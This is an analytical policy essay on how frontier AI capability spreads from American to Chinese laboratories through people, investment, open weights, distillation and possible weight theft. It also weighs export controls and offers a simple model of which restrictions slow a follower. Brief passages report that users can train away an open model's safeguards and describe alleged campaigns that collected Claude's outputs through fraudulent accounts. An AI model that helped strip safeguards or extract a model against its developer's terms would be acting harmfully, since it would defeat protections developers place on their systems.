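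The rule therefore removed experienced people within days, which no investment restriction has done. Its lasting effect is less clear. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone whose main chip was made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The chip was more advanced than many American officials had expected SMIC to make in quantity. SMIC's technical leader, Liang Mong-song, is Taiwanese, so the rule did not apply to him. Americans could also avoid the rule by giving up their citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC after a long career in Silicon Valley, later gave up his American citizenship and kept running the company.

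### Non-compete terms and trade secrets

A non-compete term bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California, where most leading American laboratories are based, doesn't enforce such terms. In the 1970s more than 35 per cent of staff at Silicon Valley electronics companies left each year. Singh and Agrawal note that several studies of non-compete terms support the view that this turnover helped know-how to spread.

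Michigan began to enforce non-compete terms in 1985, apparently by accident, when its legislature repealed an older law. This created a natural experiment, and Matt Marx and colleagues found that inventors there became about 8 per cent less likely to change employer than inventors in comparable states. They later found that enforcement also drove inventors, especially the most productive, to states where they could change jobs freely. A country that relied on non-compete terms to keep its AI know-how could similarly lose some of its best people.

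These terms delay a move more often than they prevent it. Liang Mong-song left the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2009 under a two-year restriction and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and in 2015 a Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was producing a generation of chips comparable with TSMC's. He joined SMIC in 2017.

A delay can still be valuable because AI changes so fast. Google DeepMind reportedly pays some of its British staff not to work for competitors for up to a year. If Chinese laboratories are six to nine months behind, they will have worked out many of a recruit's specific methods for themselves before the year is over. The recruit's judgement about which experiments to run will stay useful for longer.

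Trade-secret law has no such time limit, but it works best against people who copy files. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Ding had copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while preparing to start a company in China. Google found out more than a year after the copying began. Because the files were codified knowledge, prosecutors could show the jury that they were on Ding's personal account, but they would have had far less evidence if he had only remembered which designs had failed.

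Samsung, which once caught up by hiring from American companies, now risks losing know-how when rivals hire its own researchers. South Korean prosecutors said in December 2025 that one of its former researchers had written out hundreds of steps of a memory chip process by hand before joining CXMT, a Chinese rival. Written notes can serve as evidence, but the economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that people spread information when they change jobs, and that "legally imposed property rights can provide only a partial barrier".

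### China's limits on its own experts

Beijing has also begun to treat its AI researchers as carriers of knowledge that other countries want. In early 2025 Chinese officials reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. While the government was reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, officials reportedly told two of the start-up's founders not to leave the country. In 2026 Beijing introduced rules on sending experts abroad. These rules fit the main aim of its new regulation on overseas investment, since an engineer sent to train a foreign subsidiary can transfer a great deal of technology.

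An exit ban can keep know-how from leaving more reliably than a visa rule can, because the person who has it stays in the country. But a ban has to come early, and for Manus it came after the sale. There are no public data on how many moves the Chinese limits have prevented, and the 2026 rules are too new for such data to exist.

China's travel limits have drawbacks similar to those on the American side. Researchers who can't travel miss the informal conversations that helped the laser builders, and their employers learn less about what foreign rivals are doing. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home must also consider that Beijing may not let them leave again. If that keeps even a few people like Yang Zhilin abroad, China could lose more know-how than the limits protect. Chinese AI and chip companies also give their engineers shares so that they want to stay, which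 is less risky.

Restricting researchers' travel does the least to contain know-how when their employer publishes it. DeepSeek, for example, may hold an engineer's passport, but it publishes its models' weights and many of its training methods.

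## How much capability spreads through model weights and model outputs?

Anyone with enough chips can run DeepSeek's published models without investing in the company or hiring its staff. Some capability also spreads from models with private weights, because customers can train other models on the answers they buy.

### What a copy of the weights provides

Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. At about one byte per weight, DeepSeek-R1 needs about 671 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, while training its base model took about 2,000 chips. A chip shortage is therefore a much smaller obstacle to running one copy than to training a rival model, although a company with millions of users needs many copies.

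Anyone who has the weights can also adapt the model by training it further on their own examples. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. Users can train away a model's safeguards just as easily. The UK's AI Security Institute discusses this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and adds that a developer who publishes weights can no longer monitor how people use them, ban a user or withdraw the model.

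Researchers can also use the weight files to learn a model's design and measure what happens inside it as it answers. But the files don't include the training text, the programs that filtered it or any record of failed experiments, which is why Hugging Face's Open R1 project had so much to rebuild.

A copy also falls one day further behind each day because its weights don't change. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a closed model had first reached the same score 64 days earlier. By December 3, 29 days after the release, the gap was 93 days.

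### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale, and calculated

lag = today's date − the first date on which a public closed model scored at least as high

On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships were two to six months behind on the day of their release, including Llama 3.1 405B (71 days), DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) and Kimi K3 (95 days).

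On Epoch AI's own index, open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by four months, averaged over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The average was three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The method favours open-weight models, because Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

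The average gap in points was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. So a four-month lag may sound smaller than the difference a user would notice.

The lag also depends on the task. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure, but *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 per cent overall in hacking tests by Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. AISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short security tasks. On simulated multi-step attacks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had run fewer such tests.

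| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General index, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General index, average for January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

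Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, which few developers are likely to have prepared for. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests, which would make the general indexes understate the lag. The true lag is therefore probably nearer six months than three. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the lag is probably longer still if the comparison includes them.

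AISI's figures suggest that the lag in cybersecurity has shortened from the six to ten months AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. But GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when two new closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that, within about five months, Zhipu's next model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as one of those two, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If that is right, open-weight models kept pace through at least one of the jumps.

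### The best open-weight models are Chinese

A ban on publishing American weights would now do little to lengthen the lag. It would remove Ergo, but anyone could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months more advanced. It would mainly push people who want an open-weight model towards Chinese ones. The ban would have mattered more in July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 was among the best models anyone could download.

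Many American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. The Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party began investigating this in April 2026 and published their findings on November 20. They received documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used Chinese models for customer support, coding and taking inventory. The committees concluded that American businesses adopt the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance.

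Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the committees found much of the use hard to track. A developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

The committees' main concern was dependence on China. They compared the Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They recommended an American programme to develop open-weight models, and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Such a ban might make American systems safer, but it would hardly slow Chinese laboratories, which would lose no sales to Airbnb and DoorDash because neither company had paid them anything.

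The Chinese and American governments now both promote open weights. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping argued strongly for keeping AI open. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The supply of good Chinese models could still shrink. The committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

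### Learning from another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers (the teacher's) and trains a weaker model (the student) to predict them word by word. For each word, the training program calculates

loss = −log(probability the student gave to the teacher's next word)

and adjusts the student's weights to make the loss smaller. If the student gave the right word a probability of 20 per cent, the loss is 1.6. If training raises the probability to 80 per cent, the loss falls to 0.2. Somebody who holds the teacher's weights can go further and train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible word, which are more informative than the one word it chose. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually provide only the text.

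DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers, using only about four billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate. The table gives the models' scores on AIME, the competition for school students, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
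| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

On AIME, the largest student scored about 25 points higher than the Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. But no student in the table matched its teacher, and the smallest fell far short. AIME also suits distillation unusually well, because each answer follows from a clear chain of steps.

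### What American laboratories allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it considered fraudulent. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI had been making similar accusations against DeepSeek since January 2025.

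None of the three companies gave reporters an immediate response to Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek had denied part of OpenAI's earlier accusation. When the journal *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model was trained on web pages that included answers other people had generated with OpenAI's models.

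Nobody outside Anthropic can check its count, because only Anthropic has the records, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a student model learned from them. Chinese documents provide some evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output for training in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). This makes it hard to argue that Americans made up the practice, but it doesn't confirm the accusations against particular companies.

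Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate in itself, and the leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to customers who break its terms of service and its ban on access from China. Fortune (2026) questioned where such copying ends and standard industry practice begins. The distinction matters for the law and for fairness, but a student model learns just as much from answers obtained with permission as from those obtained without it.

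### How much does distillation help?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), probably the most careful independent estimate, finds that distillation reduces the compute needed by perhaps several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. OpenAI's smaller models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, suggest a similar reduction. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although GPT-5-mini did clearly worse on some tests.

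Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. That is roughly 7,700 tokens for each exchange Anthropic counted, which is plausible for long coding tasks. The total would be about 25 times the amount DeepSeek needed to train its student models on R1's answers, but less than 1 per cent of the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used for Kimi K2. A developer would still have to do nearly all of the basic training itself, and would use the copied answers in the later stages.

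A saving in compute can be converted roughly into a capability lag. Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level, so a laboratory that can't distil could wait for methods to make up the difference:

months saved = 12 × log(compute saving) ÷ log(yearly improvement in methods)

If distillation cuts the compute a laboratory needs to a third, and better methods alone cut it to a tenth each year, distillation saves a little under six months. If better methods cut it only to a third each year, distillation saves twelve months. Both figures are probably too high, because a laboratory without a model to distill from would adjust in other ways, such as paying experts to write examples.

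Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, which is roughly what many Chinese laboratories face. Developers of models that work through long tasks still need to build practice environments and let the models learn from their own mistakes. A student model can learn only from models its developer can access, so distillation helps a follower catch up but does little to put it ahead.

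The House committees went further and found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, disagrees about Kimi K3. It attributes the model's success to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms, design and training environments, and argues that distillation from closed American models contributed relatively little, at most.

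Each judgement may be right about a different company. Zhipu probably depended on American outputs more than Moonshot did, since better safeguards against distillation helped delay GLM-5.5. I am still cautious about the committees' general claim, because the public evidence is much better on how much the accused companies copied than on how much copying improved their models.

### Could someone steal the closed weights?

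A thief who copied the weights of a closed model could use its full abilities without paying for access, and the developer couldn't limit that use. The gain would be temporary. If free models are three to six months behind, stealing a released model would put the thief only that far ahead of anyone who waits for the free equivalent. An unreleased model would be worth more. The thief could also use a stolen model to train other models or to help its engineers with research.

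There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a government stealing a leading laboratory's closed weights. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a successful spy would not announce the theft and the victim might never notice. The known leaks have been less serious. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama weights online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023, but reportedly not into the systems where it builds its models.

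*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known assessment of the risk of weight theft. It identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security. The first would stop an amateur, the third should stop most criminal groups and disloyal employees, and the fifth should withstand the most capable governments when theft is a top priority. RAND judged the fifth level impossible at the time and thought laboratories would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. In the meantime, it advised them to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people use them and prepare for insiders as well as hackers.

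Laboratories have adopted some of this. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls with Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Such limits work because the files are large. At ten gigabytes a day, for example, copying a model the size of R1 would take more than two months, which gives security staff time to notice. Google DeepMind now refers to RAND's levels when setting its security targets.

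But Anthropic aimed these protections mainly at capable non-state attackers, and did not design them to stop states that target the company specifically. No leading laboratory seems to have shown publicly that it could stop a determined government. Theft is therefore a rare event that could have a large effect, and past averages are a poor guide to it.

### American controls on exporting weights

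In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created the first American export control on model weights, as part of a wider rule on AI chips. The control required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. It did not cover published weights or any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

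The control therefore has no track record to assess. Its threshold might soon have missed an important model, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third below the threshold, though it labels this estimate speculative. GPT-5 might therefore have needed no licence, while xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, would have needed one, even though Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5 slightly ahead of Grok 4.

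The bigger problem is that a licence requirement stops only willing transfers. The laboratories already guard their closed weights because their revenue depends on them, and thieves would ignore the requirement. The control could have helped with legitimate transfers, such as an American company storing its models in a foreign data centre with poor security.

### The 2026 measures against distillation

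So far the laboratories have done more than the government. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic introduced safeguards that make it harder to collect Claude's reasoning. At that time the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, and had no comprehensive policy on it. (American companies need a licence to export to anyone on the Entity List. Zhipu was already on it for other reasons.)

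The first reports suggest that the safeguards matter. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek and Zhipu among the companies whose flagship models have stalled. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November only 64 days behind a closed model, but Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before the new safeguards began. Models that Chinese laboratories train in 2027 will be a better test.

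Tighter limits also affect honest customers. Programmers use a model's written reasoning to find mistakes, and researchers use it to check whether the model is safe. Anthropic could stop nearly all distillation by selling access only to a few trusted companies, but it would lose most of the revenue that pays for its chips.

### China's draft controls

China now has leading open-weight models to protect as well as foreign ones to learn from. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until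 the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

Like the American rule, the draft does not try to control models that anyone can already download. It could affect future releases more than the American rule would have, because even simplified licensing gives officials a chance to delay a model's release. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable, so Beijing may seldom use this power. Using it often would conflict with Xi's support for open AI and give foreign companies a reason to choose other models.

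Beijing's draft export rule also would not stop foreigners from training on a Chinese model's outputs. If Moonshot kept its next model's weights in China but sold access to foreigners, they could train their own models on its answers, and Beijing would face the same problem that Anthropic has now.

### What still works after a model is public

Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, no government can recall them, even if the website hosting them deletes its copy. Putting the developer on the Entity List would not stop Americans from running the model, because the list restricts exports to the developer. Listing the developer could make its next model harder to build, mainly by limiting its access to chips.

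Governments can still restrict where people use a public model. The House committees' proposed ban on use in federal contract work would be enforceable, because contractors have to answer the government's questions and can lose their contracts. But it would not affect a criminal group or a foreign army. Chip controls also limit how many copies a user can run at once, which matters more for a national service than for a hacker with one server.

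Limits on distillation become less effective in much the same way. A laboratory that has already collected a hundred billion tokens from Claude can keep training on them, whatever Anthropic does to the laboratory's accounts. But those tokens come from an old version of Claude and will become less useful as models improve, so protecting the newest model still has value.

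## Would restricting money, weights or people slow the spread most?

A follower that loses one route to a capability can often take another. A Chinese laboratory can train its own model if it can't get a closed model's weights, or look for a Chinese investor if it loses an American one. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on what the follower does instead.

### A simple model

Suppose a follower can reach a given capability by several routes. Each route needs several inputs, which the follower gathers at the same time, so a route takes as long as its slowest input. The follower takes the fastest route:

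*T* = min over routes of (max over that route's inputs of *t*)

Here *t* is the number of months the follower needs to obtain an input, and *T* is the number of months until it has the capability.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies the same logic to AI models that a developer keeps private. An outsider waits for a substitute only as long as the fastest channel takes, among channels such as theft, distillation and foreign releases. Within a channel, gathering inputs in parallel takes as long as getting the slowest one.

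*On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) analyses a related problem for nuclear weapons programmes. One side has a limited budget for delaying tasks, for example through embargoes or military strikes. The other side sees the delays and reorganises the project to finish as early as it can. The finishing date depends on the longest chain of tasks, so delaying a task outside that chain has no effect on the date unless the delay makes another chain the longest.

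### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The follower can copy a leader's model or build one of its own.

| Route | Inputs | Time for the route |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Weights (8 months), chips to run them (4) | 8 months |
| Building | Money (3 months), chips for training (12), know-how (9) | 12 months |

Copying is faster, so *T* is eight months. The next table shows what happens when a government makes some of the inputs harder to get.

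| Restriction | Copying | Building | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Money takes 6 months longer | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Know-how takes 6 months longer | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| Weights take 12 months longer | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Weights 12 months longer, money 6 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Weights 12 months longer, know-how 6 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Weights 12 months longer, training chips 6 | 20 | 18 | 18 |

Delaying access to the weights by a year slows the follower by only four months, because it switches to building its own model. Even perfect security for the weights would not slow it any further. Restricting know-how has no effect while copying the weights is faster, but it slows the follower by three months once the weights are out of reach. Restricting money has no effect in either case, because the follower can raise the money nine months before its training chips arrive. A restriction would have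 to delay the money by more than nine months to slow the follower.

Which restriction slows the spread most depends on which input takes longest to obtain. If the weights were out of reach, know-how took 12 months and training chips took nine, delaying know-how by six months would raise *T* to 18 months, while delaying the chips by six months would raise it only to 15. People who disagree about whether to restrict chips or know-how may share the same reasoning but have different estimates of how long each takes to obtain.

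Chips are the only input that both routes need. If a restriction also delayed the chips for running a copied model by six months, a follower would need ten months to get them instead of four. That would raise *T* from eight months to ten, even with no restriction on weights. In practice, running a copy takes far fewer chips than training a model, so a follower would probably get them sooner.

### What the model leaves out

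Under the model's assumptions, no amount of one input can make up for a shortage of another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are, meaning how much each needs the others to be useful. Inputs to AI are only partly complementary, because a laboratory can make up for some missing judgement by running more experiments, and for some missing chips by writing better software.

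Money is the most flexible input. Brown and colleagues let the project's manager spend a budget to speed up slow tasks. Suppose the weights still take 20 months, but the follower can pay extra to get its training chips in 10 months instead of 12, so *T* is 10. A restriction that took away only this extra money would increase *T* to 12, even though the follower could still raise its basic funding in three months. This is the best case for restricting money, and it holds only if someone will sell the chips and no other investor will provide the extra money.

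Followers also rarely know in advance which route will be quickest. Commey treats the waiting times as random, with each channel equally likely to succeed in any month. Suppose one independent route takes eight months on average and another takes 12. The follower's average wait is then

1 ÷ (1/8 + 1/12) = 4.8 months

because either route may turn out to be lucky. Closing the slower route raises the average to eight months, whereas in the simple model it would change nothing. Restrictions on slower routes are therefore worth more than the worked example suggests. Commey's assumption probably exaggerates this benefit, because the routes are not independent. A chip shortage, for instance, slows several of them at once.

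A third gap is that copying can let a follower match an existing model but never surpass it. A government that wants to stop a rival from keeping pace should therefore focus mainly on the rival's ability to build its own models. In the worked example, a six-month delay to the training chips would then set the rival back by the full six months, while delaying the weights would have no direct effect.

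The inputs may not arrive in parallel either. Engineers learn to train large models partly by training them, so they can't gain some of the know-how until they have chips. If all nine months of learning could begin only when the chips arrived, building would take 21 months instead of 12, and each month's delay in the chips would delay the know-how as well. Over several years, however, a follower that can't buy an input may learn to make it, so restricting the input can add to the follower's know-how.

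### Four views of what matters most

The U.S. Department of the Treasury holds that investors can speed up the development of sensitive technology through their contacts and management help as well as their money. A commentary from CNAS (2023), a Washington research centre, makes the stronger claim that American investment brings "a significant transfer of knowledge" that can help Chinese start-ups grow and undercut American competitors. It counted 243 American investors that took part in funding 474 Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2023. The funding totalled $40.29 billion, but as with CSET's similar total, the American share may be much smaller.

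Not all supporters of this view want a broad ban. In *Ngor Luong Testimony* (2024), Luong, a co-author of the CSET study, advised Congress's commission on China to scope the investment programme carefully, to keep American capital and intangible benefits from reaching Chinese military AI. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal is much broader and covers any AI system.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, expects compute to decide the contest. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), Feith grants that China has world-class engineers, plenty of energy and a government able to mobilise resources. But larger models and more experiments need advanced chips, and Feith cites estimates that Nvidia's best are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's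 B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

Feith also cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. That implies China had the equivalent of about two million H100s, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone at that time. It also implies that smuggling had increased China's supply by half. The figures therefore support both Feith's claim that chips are scarce in China and the critics' claim that the controls leak. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

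Zegart and Johnston give more weight to people. They call knowledge "the ultimate portable weapon" and argue that export controls and spending on compute aren't enough on their own to counter China's growing supply of researchers. Their update for the Hoover Institution distinguishes two problems. American institutions train researchers who then leave, and China now produces frontier researchers who have never been to the United States. A better visa policy could help keep the first group, but no American rule on visas or hiring affects someone who studies in Hangzhou and takes a job there.

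Zegart and Johnston also found that DeepSeek authors with American affiliations had a median of 565 citations, compared with 249 for all the authors they studied. The gap could reflect selection as much as American training, and the errors in the underlying catalogue make it less reliable.

People can believe that talent decides the contest without wanting governments to restrict researchers' movement. Zegart and Johnston want the United States to compete harder for researchers and improve its schools. *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages*, from the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, says the flow of talent matters more than efficiency gains and calls blunt immigration limits self-defeating.

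A fourth group thinks restrictions backfire or focus on the wrong race. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* argued in 2023 that a country gains more from using AI widely across its economy than from developing it first. Hao Chen, a researcher at Harvard, makes a more recent version of this argument in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. Chen agrees that American policy has slowed China's leading laboratories, but sees their race as only one of several. Putting AI into factories also takes local government support, suppliers, and manufacturers willing to try robots, none of which comes automatically with a better model.

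The four views overlap, but each pair disagrees about at least one question of fact.

| Views | The question that divides them |
|---|---|
| Investors' expertise and compute | Does losing an American adviser delay a laboratory that is already waiting for chips? |
| Investors' expertise and talent | Do Chinese laboratories find skilled staff through American investors, or mostly without them? |
| Investors' expertise and backfire | Can Chinese investors replace the contacts and advice that American ones provided? |
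| Compute and talent | How far can skilled researchers reduce the compute needed to match the frontier? |
| Compute and backfire | Will the controls increase China's own chip production by more than they reduce its imports? |
| Talent and wide adoption | Does a country gain more from the few people who build frontier models or the many who put them to use? |

The last question is more about national wealth and power than about the capability lag. Chen could be right that adoption matters more to the economy, and Feith could also be right that chip controls slow frontier labs.

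### Do restrictions backfire?

A restriction can fail without backfiring. The United States once classed strong encryption as a munition and limited its export. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the methods spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had lifted most of the limits by 2000. The policy failed, but it would have backfired only if it had led foreigners to get strong encryption sooner. Similarly, a restriction on frontier AI backfires only if it makes the capability lag shorter than it would otherwise have been.

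Chen's main evidence is that Chinese companies supplied less than 10 per cent of China's AI chip market before the 2022 controls and nearly 50 per cent three years later. But a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more compute. Suppose China buys 90,000 foreign chips and 10,000 domestic ones of equal power. If imports then fall to 20,000 and domestic sales double to 20,000, the domestic share rises from 10 to 50 per cent, but China gets 60 per cent fewer chips. These numbers are invented, and the real market may have grown.

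Feith replies that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American restrictions. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls created China's ambition, but a weaker one to the claim that they created demand, because the controls left many of Huawei's customers little choice.

The Chinese government may also be adding to the shortage. Feith notes that by April 2026 China had received none of the H200 chips that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell. American licensing rules were strict, but Chinese officials may also have held back purchases so that laboratories would have to use Huawei's chips. If so, the government is accepting a longer lag now in the hope of a shorter one later.

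Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for another kind of backfire by counting how often developers "forked" (made a copy to work on) code for language models on GitHub. Around major American policy events, forks of China-associated projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The difference is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks, and it was largest around the chip controls. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that use less compute.

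Jin and colleagues present these results as associations. Both countries were already promoting open-source AI before the controls tightened, so some of the growth would probably have happened anyway. OpenAI also released ChatGPT within two months of the October 2022 controls and did not offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers another reason to work on open models. Forking a project also shows interest in it, not the ability to train a frontier model.

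If the controls did push Chinese companies towards open models, the main beneficiaries may have been outside China. A laboratory that publishes its weights benefits when outside developers improve them, but everybody else can use them too. American policy could then have slowed China's leading laboratories while helping the rest of the world catch up with them.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that export controls have historically had limited success in stopping technology from eventually spreading. Supporters of the controls can accept this, since they may want only a delay of a few years. It is unclear whether China's chip industry will later make up the time its laboratories are losing now. Nobody has yet shown that the controls have shortened the lag.

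### Five tests of a restriction

A restriction is more likely to lengthen the lag if the input is scarce, the follower has no good substitute and the government can enforce the limit. It is more likely to be worthwhile if it does little harm to the country imposing it and doesn't provoke a response that undoes the gain. The table applies these tests to limits meant to slow China's leading laboratories.

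| Limit on | Scarce? | Substitutes | Enforceable? | Cost to the country imposing it | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American investment | No | Chinese and other foreign investors | Yes for shares, hardly for advice | Legal work and lost returns | Raise money elsewhere |
| Movement of people | Yes for experienced staff | Home-trained staff, papers, AI models | Partly | High if researchers leave or stay away | Train and keep more researchers |
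| Closed weights | Yes | Open-weight models some months behind | Until somebody steals them | Security spending | Steal, distil or build |
| Model outputs | Partly | Other models' outputs, paid experts | Partly | Less useful products for honest customers | Hide accounts or use other models |
| Advanced chips | Yes | Weaker, smuggled or rented chips | Partly | Lost sales | Build a chip industry and retaliate |

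Investment limits do badly on the first two tests because China's leading laboratories can raise billions at home. They do better on enforcement, at least for share purchases. Their cost is fairly low, although a lawyer quoted by Wiseman and Tang expects the proposed rule to require more substantial compliance programmes. The result could be different for a young company that nobody else will fund.

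The main advantage of restricting chips is that they are physical objects few companies can make. The main weakness is that buyers can smuggle them or use them remotely. Gaps in the rules can matter as much as smuggling. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the broader chip rule in May 2025, it seems to have left Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia free to buy servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its most advanced at the time. The Commerce Department did not state that such sales needed a licence until May 31, 2026. Feith, who supports the controls, treats this as a reason to tighten them.

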